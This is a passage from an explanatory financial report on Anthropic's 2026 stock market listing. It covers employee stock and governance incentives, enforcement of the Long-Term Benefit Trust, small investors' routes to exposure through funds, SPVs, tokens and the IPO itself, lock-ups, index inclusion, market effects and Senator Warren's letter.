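The listing made many of these employees rich. If current staff held all 1.07 billion shares that Anthropic had promised as stock awards, they would have an average of about 200,000 each, worth nearly $17 million at the offer price. The typical employee probably has much less, since senior and early staff usually get more and some awards may belong to people who have left. The estimate also excludes stock options, which would raise the average.

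Going public lets staff sell this stock for cash, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* noted in June. The shares that staff and some other insiders could sell on the first day were worth over $30 billion at the closing price.

Money could make employees more independent. A researcher with $10 million can object to a release without worrying about losing their salary, and can resign if nobody listens. Wealthy staff can also pay for safety research elsewhere. But some of the people most committed to the mission may decide they can now do more good outside the company. If the most cautious employees leave first, those who remain will be more likely to side with the founders against the trustees.

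But the stock they haven't sold gives them a financial reason to oppose a long safety delay. If a delay cut the share price by a fifth, an employee with 200,000 shares would lose about $3.3 million. Class E shares carry no financial rights, but the people voting them may own a lot of Class A stock. They would have to judge whether a delay was worthwhile while knowing roughly how much money they would lose. They faced a similar conflict before the IPO, but they didn't see the share price change every day.

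New recruits may also care less about the mission than the people who took a risk on a small company with an unusual purpose in 2021. Anyone who joins in 2027 will be choosing one of the most valuable companies in the world. Anthropic can still hire people who care about safety, but it will be harder to tell them from applicants who have learned to say they do.

### Who could enforce the protections?

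**A court** could enforce the directors' duty to balance the company's aims, but only if shareholders sue. Under Delaware law, shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation can sue over this duty if together they own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offer price, $2 million is about 24,000 shares, so a small group could qualify. People harmed by AI who own no stock can't sue over this duty, even though the directors are supposed to consider their interests.

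Winning would be difficult, because a judge would ask whether the directors' decision was defensible, not whether it was the best one. Directors who had discussed the risks and recorded their reasons would usually meet that standard. A court is more likely to help when a rule is precise. If the founders tried to elect a director to one of the trust's seats, for example, the trustees could ask a judge to declare the election invalid.

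Shareholders can also sue over false statements in the prospectus. If Anthropic had hidden a serious safety failure, people who bought the stock could seek compensation for their losses. This gives the company a strong reason to disclose incidents but doesn't require it to prevent them. Broad statements about benefiting humanity would also be hard to prove false.

**The trustees** have the most useful power, because they can replace a majority of the board without going to court or proving that anyone broke the law. This power works only if they are willing to use it and the founders and staff don't overrule them.

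It is less clear who could make the trustees act. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critique written before the IPO, noted that the company and some of its stockholders could enforce the trust. But the trustees choose most of the company's board, so the company is unlikely to sue them for being too passive. The critique's other complaint was that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust under terms that Anthropic had not published. Anthropic has since published the trust and founder agreements as exhibits to its S-1, so outsiders can at least check whether everyone follows them.

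**Ordinary shareholders** can sell their shares, bring one of these lawsuits or vote with the 49.9%, but they can't remove the founders or the trustees. Nasdaq classes Anthropic as a "controlled company", which exempts it from some of the exchange's rules on independent directors.

None of these groups could use the share structure to make Anthropic keep its promise to support an industry-wide slowdown. The trustees could elect directors who favour a slowdown, but the other AI companies would still have to agree to it.

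## How were small investors exposed to Anthropic before and after the listing?

Small investors had no ordinary way to buy Anthropic's shares until 19 November 2026. Many wanted to invest long before then, and fund managers, brokers and crypto exchanges sold them substitutes. Some of these cost many times what the underlying shares were worth, and others may have had no shares behind them.

### Shares in Amazon and Google

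The simplest substitute for Anthropic shares was stock in a listed company that owned part of Anthropic, such as Amazon or Google's parent, Alphabet. Buyers paid no extra fee, and nobody could dispute that they owned the stock.

But buying Amazon or Google shares was mostly a bet on those companies' other businesses. Amazon's 14.6% of Anthropic's existing shares was worth about $160 billion at the offer price, and the shares it could still get by converting its notes were worth almost $130 billion more. If Amazon is worth about $2.5 trillion, Anthropic accounts for roughly 12% of that, so a doubling of Anthropic's share price would add only about 12% to Amazon's. A bad year in online shopping could easily cancel that gain. Google's 13.4% stake was worth about $147 billion, but its parent company earns most of its money from advertising.

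### Funds at many times their value

A few listed funds own shares in private companies. The best known is the Fundrise Innovation Fund (VCX), which joined the New York Stock Exchange on 19 March. Its manager, Fundrise, listed Anthropic as the largest holding in February, at 21% of the fund. The fund charges 1.85% a year in management fees, according to Fundrise's *The public ticker for private tech*.

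VCX is a closed-end fund, which has a fixed number of shares that investors buy from one another. The share price can therefore differ widely from the fund's net asset value (NAV), the value of its holdings per share. Closed-end funds usually trade below NAV. Ji reports in *The hot Fundrise VCX fund falls 45% as IPO mania subsides* that VCX reached $575 within a week of listing, when its NAV was $18.26.

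Someone who bought at the peak paid $575 for $18.26 of assets, of which about $3.80 was Anthropic. If Anthropic's shares then quadrupled and the rest of the fund stayed the same, the Anthropic part would grow to about $15.30 and the NAV to just under $30. If the fund then traded at its NAV, the buyer would have lost about 95% of their money.

VCX's price did fall almost that far, to $31.41 by 18 September, according to the data site Arkolith. Few people probably paid the peak price, but VCX still cost more than 11 times its NAV the next day.

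Most people who could have profited from the spike could not sell. The blogger at Financial Samurai had invested before the listing, but a lock-up prevented the sale of those shares until August.

Investors had also seen this happen before with Destiny Tech100, a similar fund. It traded as high as $105 in March 2024, when its NAV was less than $5. Two years later its NAV had risen to $19.97, but its price had fallen 72% from the peak, to $29.35.

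By the morning of Anthropic's listing, Destiny's premium may have turned into a discount. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Destiny Tech100 (DXYZ) trading at a 35% discount to NAV* (2026) cites a trader who claimed to have bought at $24.26, 35% below NAV. Nobody has confirmed that figure, and a NAV based on private valuations can be months out of date. EconoTimes' *Fundrise Innovation Fund Falls 8.6% Before Anthropic Trading* (2026) reports that Destiny also fell, by 4.8%. Investors had good reason to pay less for either fund because they would soon be able to buy Anthropic shares directly.

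It can also be hard to see what these funds own. The three largest positions in VCX's March filing were stakes in limited partnerships, according to the filings site Equibles, and a small investor can't tell from names like DBH1 LP alone which company's shares the partnerships hold.

### Pooled vehicles and doubtful shares

A special purpose vehicle (SPV) pools money from several investors to make a single investment. It might buy shares from an early employee or buy into another SPV that claims to own some. US rules generally limit SPVs to people above a certain income or wealth, so their typical customer was a doctor or a former company founder.

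*Inside the fraud-ripe feeding frenzy to snag Anthropic shares* (Garfinkle, 2026) describes how scarce the real shares were. In late April, Anthropic gave investors 48 hours to say how much they wanted to put into its next funding round. One market insider guessed that investors were trying to put as much as $1 trillion into $30 billion to $50 billion of stock. Brokers repeatedly offered the same blocks of shares, and some investment vehicles had more than four layers, each with its own fees. The insider had seen fees of 20% upfront, 2% a year and more than 30% of any profit.

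Suppose someone put $10,000 into such a vehicle and Anthropic's shares doubled within a year. The upfront fee would leave $8,000 to invest, which would become $16,000. The vehicle would take 30% of the $6,000 profit and a $200 annual fee, leaving the investor with $14,000, a 40% gain.

That assumes the shares existed and the vehicle had a right to them. In a notice first published in February, Anthropic (2026) warned that any transfer of its stock without board approval was void and that it did not let SPVs buy its shares. It would not recognise the buyers as stockholders. It advised anyone offered an investment in Anthropic, even an indirect one, to "assume that it is invalid".

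By May the notice listed eight trading platforms, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026). Two of them, Forge and Hiive, replied that they handled only transfers the issuer had approved, and Anthropic later took Forge off the list.

Axios doubted that Anthropic would do much to enforce the ban, because a legal fight with so many small holders could have delayed its IPO. Some vehicles would also be almost impossible to detect, because their managers sign a contract with an approved shareholder, who keeps the shares and promises to pass on the gains. Delaware law also requires a shareholder's agreement to any restriction that a company imposes after they bought their shares.

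An SPV investor might therefore own a valid claim to Anthropic shares, a promise from a stranger who owns some, or nothing. Investors could not necessarily tell which right after the IPO, because even a vehicle that held shares would generally have to wait for the lock-up to end before it could sell them.

Regulators have pursued cases in which the shares allegedly did not exist. In August, the SEC charged a New York man and three entities he controlled with defrauding retail investors in a $74 million pre-IPO scheme (Newsfile, 2026). More cases followed in September, including one over non-existent stakes in start-ups such as SpaceX and OpenAI. *When pre-IPO shares are too good to be true* (Oreskovic, 2026) describes another case, in which two men allegedly told a couple that their $750,000 had grown to $4.1 million. One of the men called the allegations "completely false".

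None of these accounts mentions fake Anthropic shares. Clara Vydyanath, who has worked in the market for private shares since 2018, told Garfinkle she saw little outright fraud but a lot of misrepresentation. Investors can lose money from either, though the difference matters in court.

### Tokens and bets on the price

Crypto firms sold exposure to Anthropic in smaller pieces through tokens, which are digital records that owners can trade on a blockchain. Some sellers marketed the tokens as Anthropic shares or claims on those shares. In its notice, which also covers these tokens, Anthropic warns that they may be worthless because it restricts transfers of its shares.

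In a tokenised fund, by contrast, the fund owns the investments and the token represents a share of the fund. In September, the investment firm ARK put a fund with stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI on the Ethereum blockchain. Lange (2026), in *ARK Invest CEO Democratizes Access to OpenAI and Anthropic Through Blockchain Fund*, warns that holders may be unable to sell when they want to. The blockchain makes shares of the fund easier to transfer, but holders still need to find a buyer.

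Perpetual futures were available on Hyperliquid and, according to *Anthropic warns investors against unauthorized share trading platforms*, on OKX. Anthropic's restrictions can't void such a contract, but the buyer has no vote and no claim on the company.

Buyers could also lose money quickly. Hyperliquid's contracts implied a valuation of $2.15 trillion in mid-September. If that figure was fully diluted, someone who bought then and held until the close on the first day of trading was down about 19%. Someone who had borrowed to take a position five times their stake would have lost nearly all of that stake.

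### The retail share of the IPO

The IPO gave most individuals their first chance to buy Anthropic shares directly. In late October, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic might set aside up to 20% of the offering for retail investors (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic weighs up to 20% of IPO for retail*). News reports on the day of the listing still cited that ceiling (for example, Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*).

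Individuals ended up with less. The final prospectus says only that the retail share was under 20%, while Yicai's *Anthropic IPO中约15%股份售予散户投资者* (2026) puts it at about 15%. That would be 147 million of the 980 million shares, worth $12.2 billion at the offer price.

The brokers included Charles Schwab, Fidelity, Robinhood, SoFi, E*TRADE and Trade-PMR, according to *Anthropic IPO* (Bercea, 2026), a summary of the prospectus. Their customers paid the same $83 as the large funds. They had to request shares in advance, with no guarantee of getting any, and learned the result on the first day of trading. Brokers could set their own eligibility rules. Anthropic also offered shares to the public in Canada, Australia, Japan, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and parts of the European Economic Area.

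Robinhood's Steven Quirk said every customer who wanted the stock got at least one share, though demand far exceeded supply. About 1,200 institutions also applied, but more than half received nothing, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in 中财网's *Anthropic“超级IPO”* (2026). European funds did especially badly.

But one share was only an $83 investment at the offer price. An early investor said orders for the whole offering came to ten times the shares available, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). A customer who asked for $10,000 of stock and received a tenth of it would have had 12 shares and a gain of about $170 at the first day's close. Brokers have not published what a typical customer received.

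IPO researcher Jay Ritter calculated that the first-day rise meant about $20 billion in forgone proceeds, a record (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic just set an IPO record nobody’s bragging about*). That total probably includes the private sale to seven companies, since buyers in the IPO alone gained about $16 billion. If individuals held 15% of the offering, their share of that gain was about $2.4 billion.

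### Buying at $83 or at $111.50

Anyone who missed out could buy on the market, where shares opened at $111.50. The table compares $10,000 invested at each price, ignoring fees and tax.

| Date and share price | Bought at $83 | Bought at $111.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November, close: about $97 | $11,700 | $8,700 |
| 24 November, close: $81.91 | $9,870 | $7,350 |
| 2 December, during trading: $109.92 | $13,240 | $9,860 |

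*Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (Faridi, 2026) gives the November low, and *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week* (Moadel, 2026) gives the December price. Whatever the price does next, an investor who bought at the open will have about a quarter less than one who put the same amount into the IPO.

Small investors as a group seem to have put little new money into Anthropic on the first day. The data firm Vanda Research estimated that their combined purchases and sales would reach $700 million to $800 million, the most for any IPO since its records began in 2012. Purchases exceeded sales by only $50 million to $60 million, about half the figure for SpaceX's debut. MarketWatch puts the day's total volume at 857 million shares, worth more than $80 billion, so individuals accounted for less than 1% of it, and most of the people who overpaid that morning were probably professionals.

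Vanda's figures imply that individuals sold about $350 million of stock, or around 3.5 million shares, only about 2% of what they had apparently received in the IPO. Either nearly all of them kept their shares, or Vanda's data miss many of their trades. Brokers often discourage quick sales by excluding those sellers from later IPOs.

### How index funds come to own the shares

Many people will own Anthropic through index funds without placing an order. A stock index is a list of companies with a weight for each, and an index fund buys whatever is on the list in those proportions, without its manager deciding whether a share is worth the price. Employers often put workers' retirement savings into such funds by default, so a saver can become a shareholder without knowing it. Most of these savers already owned a little of Anthropic before the listing, through their funds' shares in Amazon and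 Alphabet.

Index compilers used to make most newly listed companies wait for the next scheduled review. Several now have fast-entry rules for very large IPOs, so that their indexes don't leave out an important company for months. CRSP, whose indexes several big Vanguard funds follow, has allowed entry after about five trading days, as have FTSE Russell's global indexes. MSCI has allowed it after about ten. Under such rules, the earliest dates for adding Anthropic were 25 November, its fifth trading day, and 3 December, its tenth, but neither is a confirmed date of addition.

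In early 2026, Nasdaq proposed letting the largest newly listed companies join its Nasdaq-100 index after 15 trading days. On that timetable, Anthropic could enter around 10 December.

The S&P 500 has traditionally been much harder to join. Its rules have required about a year of trading and a net profit both in the latest quarter and over the latest four quarters combined. Anthropic's net loss of $104 billion in nine months is a serious obstacle. A large fall in its share price could help it meet the profit requirement, because the company would record a gain on Amazon's notes.

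Most broad indexes count only the shares the public can trade, which keeps Anthropic's weight low for now. About 1.44 billion shares could trade on the first day, including those that staff were free to sell, and at $100 each they are worth $144 billion. If the whole US stock market is worth about $70 trillion, those shares make up about 0.2% of it, so someone with $50,000 in a fund that tracks the market would own about $100 of Anthropic. If all 13.35 billion existing shares counted, that person would own about $950.

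The funds will have to buy more shares as more become tradable, so some of the shares insiders sell over the next year will end up in ordinary retirement accounts.

### The lock-up schedule

The final prospectus divides most existing holders into two groups. The founders and certain investors with more than 0.5% of the fully diluted shares have a lock-up of up to 365 days, while the other group has one of up to 180 days. Both groups can sell in stages, and the amounts below are maximums.

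| When | Shares released | Total free to trade |
|---|---|---|
| IPO | 1.127 billion | 1.13 billion |
| 19 November 2026 (staff, and officers and directors other than founders) | 315 million | 1.44 billion |
| 15 December | 303 million | 1.75 billion |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million | 2.05 billion |
| 19 January | 353 million | 2.40 billion |
| 2 February | 353 million | 2.75 billion |
| After the 2026 annual results | 1.7 billion | 4.45 billion |
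| After the first-quarter results, or by 17 May 2027 | up to 3.0 billion | over 7 billion |
| After the third-quarter results, or by 18 November 2027 | the remainder, including most founders' shares | all |

Smaller batches fall between the later dates. The non-voting shares that the seven companies bought privately have no lock-up, but securities law restricts their resale.

Some insiders have already sold shares. Moadel mentions a $75 million sale by the chief financial officer. That sale alone is weak evidence about the company's prospects, since executives often sell after years of being unable to.

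### Why a small supply makes the price jump

Only about a tenth of Anthropic's existing shares could trade in the first weeks, and many of their owners did not want to sell. If one in ten of the 1.44 billion tradable shares were for sale at around $100, funds that suddenly wanted to buy $20 billion of stock would need 200 million shares but find only 144 million. The price would have to rise until more owners agreed to sell. If all 13.35 billion shares could trade and one in ten were for sale, the funds could buy their 200 million from a supply of 1.3 billion and hardly move the price.

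The reverse happens when a few large holders want to sell and few buyers are ready. Anthropic's shares traded between $73.85 and $115.10 in their first two weeks. No news about the business easily explains a range that wide, although the whole market was also unsettled.

A small supply can also keep the price too high. Investors who think a stock is overpriced usually have to borrow shares to bet against it, and there are few to borrow when most are locked up. Optimists then have more influence on the price than pessimists. VCX was an extreme case, because most of its earlier investors couldn't sell while newcomers were paying 31 times NAV.

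CME Group, which runs futures exchanges, plans to launch Anthropic stock futures on 21 December. These will make it easier to bet against the stock without borrowing shares. They will also let people take large positions with little money, which could add to the swings in the share price.

### Is wider access good for small investors?

The case for letting individuals invest early is that private investors had already received much of the growth by the IPO, with Anthropic's valuation roughly quadrupling after its February funding round. But in the offering, individuals paid the same price as large funds, had undisputed ownership of their shares and could read the accounts before buying. Of the earlier routes, only Amazon or Google stock offered anything close to that.

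However, a company may want individual buyers for reasons that don't benefit those buyers. Dina quotes a PitchBook analyst who called retail money "less sensitive to price". Such buyers help a company sell at a higher valuation, and some will pay more than a careful investor would.

Anthropic is also unusually hard to value because of the complications in its share count and its reported losses. Analysts' ratings may not help much, since investment banks employ many of these analysts and 22 banks had just earned fees from the IPO. Moadel counted 14 analysts who recommended buying, three who recommended holding and none who recommended selling, with an average target of about $131.

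Small investors fared worse before the listing, when they couldn't buy Anthropic's shares directly, than they have so far since. A buyer at VCX's peak lost about 95%, while a buyer of Anthropic's shares at $83 was down just over 1% at the 24 November close. However, this comparison covers only two weeks of trading, and most of Anthropic's shares have yet to reach the market.

Savers in index funds have the least choice about owning Anthropic, but their stakes are very small. Someone with $100 of Anthropic in a $50,000 retirement account would hardly notice the direct loss if the company failed, though the failure would also hurt their other shares. Their stake will grow as the lock-ups end and the people who know the company best become free to sell.

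## How did the listing affect rivals and the wider market?

Anthropic affected other companies' share prices well before its own shares were listed. Early in 2026, software and IT stocks fell sharply because investors feared that its AI tools would disrupt those businesses, according to *AI giant Anthropic files for US IPO*. The IPO could also affect the share prices of companies that have never competed with Anthropic.

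### How one IPO can move other prices

A fund manager who has no spare cash and wants to buy $50 million of Anthropic shares must sell $50 million of something else. Other AI stocks are a likely choice, because selling them keeps the fund's total bet on AI about the same. "That money is coming from somewhere," the portfolio manager Jed Ellerbroek said on the day of the debut, in The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends sharply lower as Anthropic's debut fails to revive AI* (2026).

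Only the sale of new shares takes money out of the market in this way. Once trading begins, every dollar a buyer spends on Anthropic goes to a seller, who can put it into other stocks. The $80 billion of first-day trading therefore took no money from other companies overall.

To buy Anthropic shares, index funds also have to sell a little of their other holdings, at first only about $2 of every $1,000. The earliest they could do this was 25 November, so their trades did not cause the falls in the debut week, though some traders may have sold in anticipation.

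A public share price also changes what investors will pay for similar companies, since they no longer have to guess from private funding rounds. *The SEC Should Block Anthropic’s IPO to Protect the Public* (Scherer, 2026) puts Anthropic's non-cancellable spending commitments to Amazon, AMD, Broadcom, Google and Microsoft at a total of at least $582 billion. Shareholders in these suppliers, such as Broadcom's, can now use Anthropic's published accounts to judge whether it is able to pay.

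In June, investors were preparing for three huge share sales. Axios noted that SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI could all go public within the year at more than $1 trillion each. No company had ever gone public on a US exchange at that valuation. Google was planning to raise another $80 billion for its AI projects. The Week's *OpenAI* (2026) asked whether investors had enough money to fund them all.

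Investors probably had enough money for all three offerings. SpaceX raised $85.7 billion and Anthropic $93.5 billion, and OpenAI would raise $75 billion if it sold 5% of itself at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The total of about $254 billion is less than 0.4% of the value of the US stock market, which is about $70 trillion. Companies in the S&P 500 pay their shareholders at least $1.5 trillion a year through dividends and share buybacks, so the three sales would use up about two months of that cash.

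As lock-ups expire, insiders can sell 1.6 billion Anthropic shares by early February. At $100 each, those shares are worth $160 billion, well over the size of the IPO. But insiders who sell may put the money into other stocks, whereas Anthropic will spend much of what it raised on computing.

### The debut and the days around it

US shares had fallen for five days in a row when Anthropic began trading. ABC News' *Anthropic forges ahead with its IPO even as AI fears mount* (2026) describes how nervous investors had become. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, had fallen 15.5% on 14 October over fears that it could not borrow cheaply enough to grow. In November they rose 25% in one day and fell 7% the next. Texas and Georgia had just elected governors who promised to stop new data-centre construction.

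Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, had also resigned the week before. According to *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026), the scandal behind his departure was likely to bring closer scrutiny of the industry's exports.

On the morning of 19 November, strong demand for Anthropic's shares seemed to end the stock market's slump. The S&P 500 rose as much as 1.3% but closed down 2% (Associated Press, *Wall Street continues on losing streak as Dow drops 1,100 points*, 2026). AI stocks reversed even more sharply.

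| | Early high | Close | Fall from high to close |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | +1.3% | –2.0% | 3% |
| Nvidia | +4.7% | –3.3% | 8% |
| Micron | +7.8% | –2.1% | 9% |
| CoreWeave | +10.5% | –6.1% | 15% |
| Anthropic (compared with its offer price) | +39% | +17% | 16% |

Asian markets fell by up to 4% early on Friday. Anthropic was down 9% soon after the US market opened, according to the Associated Press's *U.S. stocks open lower as tech sell-off continues and Anthropic falls 9%* (2026). The S&P 500 ended the day about 3% lower and the Nasdaq-100 about 4.6% lower, based on prices in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic IPO retail demand topped SpaceX, a landmark AI listing signal* (2026). That weekend, the site reported that South Korea had activated its stock market stabilisation fund for the first time since 2008.

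On Monday 23 November, Nvidia's board approved Huang's return. CoreWeave rose 21%, the cloud company Oracle 12%, and the S&P 500 about 4%, according to *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles* (Moadel, 2026). Anthropic fell another 4% that afternoon, to $85.58.

### How much of this was Anthropic's doing?

In his *Stock Market Today* headline, Duprey (2026) blamed the IPO for two days of losses. That is hard to believe, because a 2% fall in a $70 trillion market is $1.4 trillion, about 15 times what Anthropic raised.

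Selling shares can reduce the stock market's total value by more than the amount sold. The economists Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen estimate that each dollar investors move into or out of the market changes its value by about $5. On that estimate, the IPO could have lowered the value of other shares by about $470 billion, or 0.7%. That would be a third of the first day's fall, but only if buyers raised all the money by selling US shares that day.

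Some funds probably did sell other stocks on 19 November to pay for their Anthropic shares. Buyers learned on the night of the 18th how many shares they would get, and the sale closed on the 20th. US stock trades settle in one business day, so selling on the 19th would raise the cash in time. But the market rose that morning, hours after those funds had learned their allocations. Others might have sold earlier, since Anthropic published its price range on 10 November and the losing streak began two days later.

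The fall also had several other causes. Federal Reserve minutes released on 18 November showed that almost all officials expected to raise interest rates further, and traders put the chance of a December rise at 94%. Higher rates make shares less attractive relative to bonds. More than 90% of S&P 500 stocks fell on the day of the debut. *U.S. stocks plunge as Anthropic debut fails to lift AI trade* (Xinhua, 2026) lists consumer companies and health care as the worst sectors, and *Dow Drops 1,100 Points as Anthropic Pops 17%* (Dittman, 2026) reports that technology was not the main drag. Technology should have been the weakest sector if investors had mostly been selling AI stocks to pay for Anthropic shares.

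Some stocks fell because of bad news about the companies themselves. Shares in the retailer Williams-Sonoma fell 15% after it reported disappointing sales. AMD shares fell almost 8% after the investigative outlet Hunterbrook said its affiliated fund was betting against the chip maker.

Anthropic probably had more influence on the swings in AI stocks during the day. Those stocks rose with the excitement over its debut and fell back as its price did. Investors seem to have treated Anthropic's price as a sign of demand for AI in general, which would affect Nvidia and CoreWeave even if nobody sold shares in those companies to buy Anthropic's. The shares could also have moved together because worries about interest rates hit all of them that afternoon.

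Monday's rebound is the best evidence that the IPO was not the main cause of the market's fall. The return of Nvidia's chief executive lifted the whole market, even though Anthropic's new shares were still on the market and their price was still falling. The S&P 500 ended about 1% above its close on the day of Anthropic's debut and about 1% below its level the day before the debut. At most, some investors may have moved money back from Anthropic into the companies that sell it computing power.

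AI companies' fundraising could also hurt share prices more slowly, by keeping interest rates higher than they would otherwise be. Austan Goolsbee, the president of the Chicago Fed, warned on the day of the debut that data-centre construction and spending in anticipation of future wealth could overheat the economy. Anthropic's IPO pays for data centres and made thousands of people richer on paper. Its own contribution to inflation must be small, but the whole industry's spending could be enough to affect interest rates.

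### What happened after SpaceX listed

SpaceX's IPO in June, which was nearly as large as Anthropic's, had already tested whether the market could absorb a sale of this size. It did not prevent the S&P 500 from reaching a record high in October, though other good news may have hidden some damage.

SpaceX's shareholders fared worse. The shares closed their first day at about $161, but in early August they traded below $105, according to 鲍. That was 22% below the $135 IPO price and 35% below the first close, and it valued the company at about $1.4 trillion. By 25 August the shares were back at around the IPO price, and they later rose above it.

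Shortly before Anthropic's backers forecast a $2 trillion valuation in mid-August, investors in the year's other giant IPO had large paper losses. Those losses might have made some fund managers more careful about Anthropic's price, although nobody has said so publicly.

Anthropic fell below its offer price much sooner than SpaceX did. It closed at $81.91 on its fourth day of trading, and its lowest price in the first two weeks, $73.85, was 11% below the offer. SpaceX's recovery shows that an early fall need not last, but it is only a loose guide to Anthropic because SpaceX also had an established rocket business when it listed.

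### OpenAI waits until 2027

OpenAI announced on 8 June, a week after Anthropic, that it had filed confidentially for an IPO, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that week that he expected it to go public within a year, according to TechNews' *傳 OpenAI 預計一年內上市，奧特曼透露已申請 IPO* (2026). Axios had expected OpenAI's accounts to be public by the time Anthropic set its price, which would have let investors compare the two companies.

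Later that month, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's plans had changed. The CNBC journalist David Faber disagreed, arguing that many investors had assumed a 2026 listing without much evidence that OpenAI had ever planned one (Richmond, 2026, *OpenAI IPO May Not Be Coming Anytime Soon, Veteran Journalist Says*).

In September, Altman ruled out listing OpenAI in 2026, calling a listing "ill-advised", according to Randall's *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (2026). He cited safety, because OpenAI still had work to do on aligning its models and on getting companies and governments to cooperate. It was also under no pressure to list, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic上市前夕 奥特曼重申OpenAI上市计划 此前曾因安全考量暂缓* (2026), which reports both points.

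On 18 November, the day Anthropic set its price, Altman said at a conference that OpenAI would eventually go public but gave no date. Stan reports that OpenAI plans to list in 2027. This would not necessarily be a delay, because "within a year" of June 2026 already allowed for a listing as late as June 2027.

Altman also told the news site Semafor that week that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply. Anthropic's IPO partly supports his claim, since investors reportedly ordered ten times as many shares as were on offer. But investors often order more than they want when they expect to receive only a fraction. Demand also depends on the price. Investors wanted far more shares than were available at $83, but there were soon more sellers than buyers at $111.50. Altman also has a reason to describe demand as strong, because his company will have shares to sell next year.

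Waiting lets OpenAI see how investors react to Anthropic's accounts before it publishes its own, but it gives up the chance to set the standard for how AI developers present their finances. Gil Luria, an analyst at DA Davidson, said the first of the two companies to list could set that standard to suit its own business.

OpenAI's value now depends partly on Anthropic's share price, because investors can apply Anthropic's revenue multiple to the $70 billion run rate that OpenAI expected by the end of 2026. At Anthropic's opening price, the multiple was about 30, which would make OpenAI worth $2.1 trillion. By the close on 24 November, a few days later, it had fallen to about 22, which would make OpenAI worth $1.5 trillion even if its own business had not changed. Investors would also need to adjust for the companies' different ways of counting revenue, which should give OpenAI a somewhat higher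 multiple.

OpenAI may also have to compete with sales of Anthropic shares. Up to 3 billion shares, worth $300 billion at $100 each, come out of lock-up by mid-May 2027. Demand for IPOs can also fall sharply. Nearly 400 companies went public in the United States in 2021, but only 71 did the following year. Luria had described the two companies as racing to list "before capital runs out".

### Amazon's and Google's stakes

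Anthropic's largest outside investors will now report a value for their holdings based largely on the market price at the end of each quarter. While Anthropic was private, they could usually revalue their shares only when an event such as a funding round provided a new price.

| Anthropic's share price | Amazon's shares | Amazon's shares and notes | Google's shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| $81.91 (24 November close) | $159 billion | $286 billion | $145 billion |
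| $83 (offer price) | $161 billion | $290 billion | $147 billion |
| $97.17 (first close) | $189 billion | $339 billion | $172 billion |
| $109.92 (2 December, during trading) | $213 billion | $384 billion | $195 billion |

The first column of values counts the 1.94 billion shares Amazon owns, and the second adds the 1.55 billion it can still get from its convertible notes. Between 24 November and 2 December, Amazon's whole position gained almost $100 billion, more than the company's profit for its last financial year.

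Under US accounting rules, changes in the value of shares in a listed company generally count towards the owner's profit, even if the owner sells nothing. If Google had last valued its stake at the June price of about $59 a share, it would record a gain of roughly $42 billion at a share price of $83. Amazon's gain on the shares it owns would be about $47 billion. Amazon has accounted for its convertible notes differently, so changes in their value mostly stay out of its profit until it converts them.

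These gains bring in no cash and are a poor measure of how well Amazon or Google is selling its own products. They can also reverse, since every $10 fall in Anthropic's share price cuts the value of Amazon's stake by about $19 billion and Google's by about $18 billion. Both companies may therefore report huge profits in one quarter and much smaller ones in the next because Anthropic's share price changed.

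### Senator Warren's letter

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Dario Amodei on 27 October, the day after Anthropic published its S-1. She warned that the IPO could bring volatility and risk into the financial system, and asked for answers by 3 November.

杨 (2026), in *Anthropic一天两被问询 IPO文件引美议员关注*, summarises the US lawmaker's questions to Anthropic. She asked whether its safety controls matched the abilities of its models, and how raising money on the stock market would affect the risks. She also asked about its ties to large technology companies that invest in it, sell it computing power and buy its products. She asked Anthropic to explain the spending it could not cancel, and to say how much of its revenue growth came from customers with no investment or financing link to it.

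Nvidia is an example of the ties she meant. It sells chips to Anthropic and agreed to buy an estimated $10 billion of its shares alongside the IPO. If Anthropic spends that money on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia has in effect paid for some of its own sales.

Stan's account of the letter, written after trading began, mentions no reply. Anthropic did publish an amended filing on 2 November, a day before the deadline, which answered part of one question in the letter by giving the $895.4 billion total for its compute commitments. The letter had no legal force, and the IPO went ahead in the week Anthropic had planned. Warren issued another statement on 18 November, according to Targeted News Service.

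In June, Warren and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require a government research office to collect data on financial firms' exposure to AI, as described in the Senate Banking Committee's *Ahead of Committee Hearing on AI and the American Dream* (2026). After Anthropic's S-1 came out, she warned that the company could leave "Americans holding the bag", according to Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Warren Warns AI Giant* (2026).

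Scherer makes the fullest case for her concern, arguing that Anthropic's $582 billion of firm commitments are effectively debts because it must pay them whether or not it can afford to. He expected its total commitments to reach at least $1 trillion by the end of the year. He thinks weak demand and fierce competition will make it very hard to earn that much, and that workers, small investors and pensioners will bear the losses.

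The danger to the financial system comes mainly from other companies borrowing against Anthropic's promises to pay them. Suppose a developer borrows $10 billion to build a data centre because Anthropic has signed a long lease. If Anthropic stops paying, the developer may be unable to repay its lenders. An insurer or pension fund that lent to the developer could then lose money even if it never owned Anthropic shares.

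But Anthropic had made most of these commitments before it sold any shares to the public, and the IPO made it better able to meet them. The November share sales raised its cash from 23% to 43% of the $582 billion, and shareholders, unlike lenders, can't demand their money back. If the SEC had blocked the sale, as Scherer wanted, Anthropic's suppliers and their lenders would have depended on a financially weaker customer.

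A fall in Anthropic's shares would do limited damage by itself. Its existing shares were worth $1.3 trillion at the first day's close. If they had become worthless, the direct loss would have been slightly less than the US market lost that day. Share price crashes have usually harmed banks less than waves of bad loans have. The collapse of technology stocks from 2000 was followed by a mild recession, whereas mortgage losses in 2008 nearly brought down the banking system.

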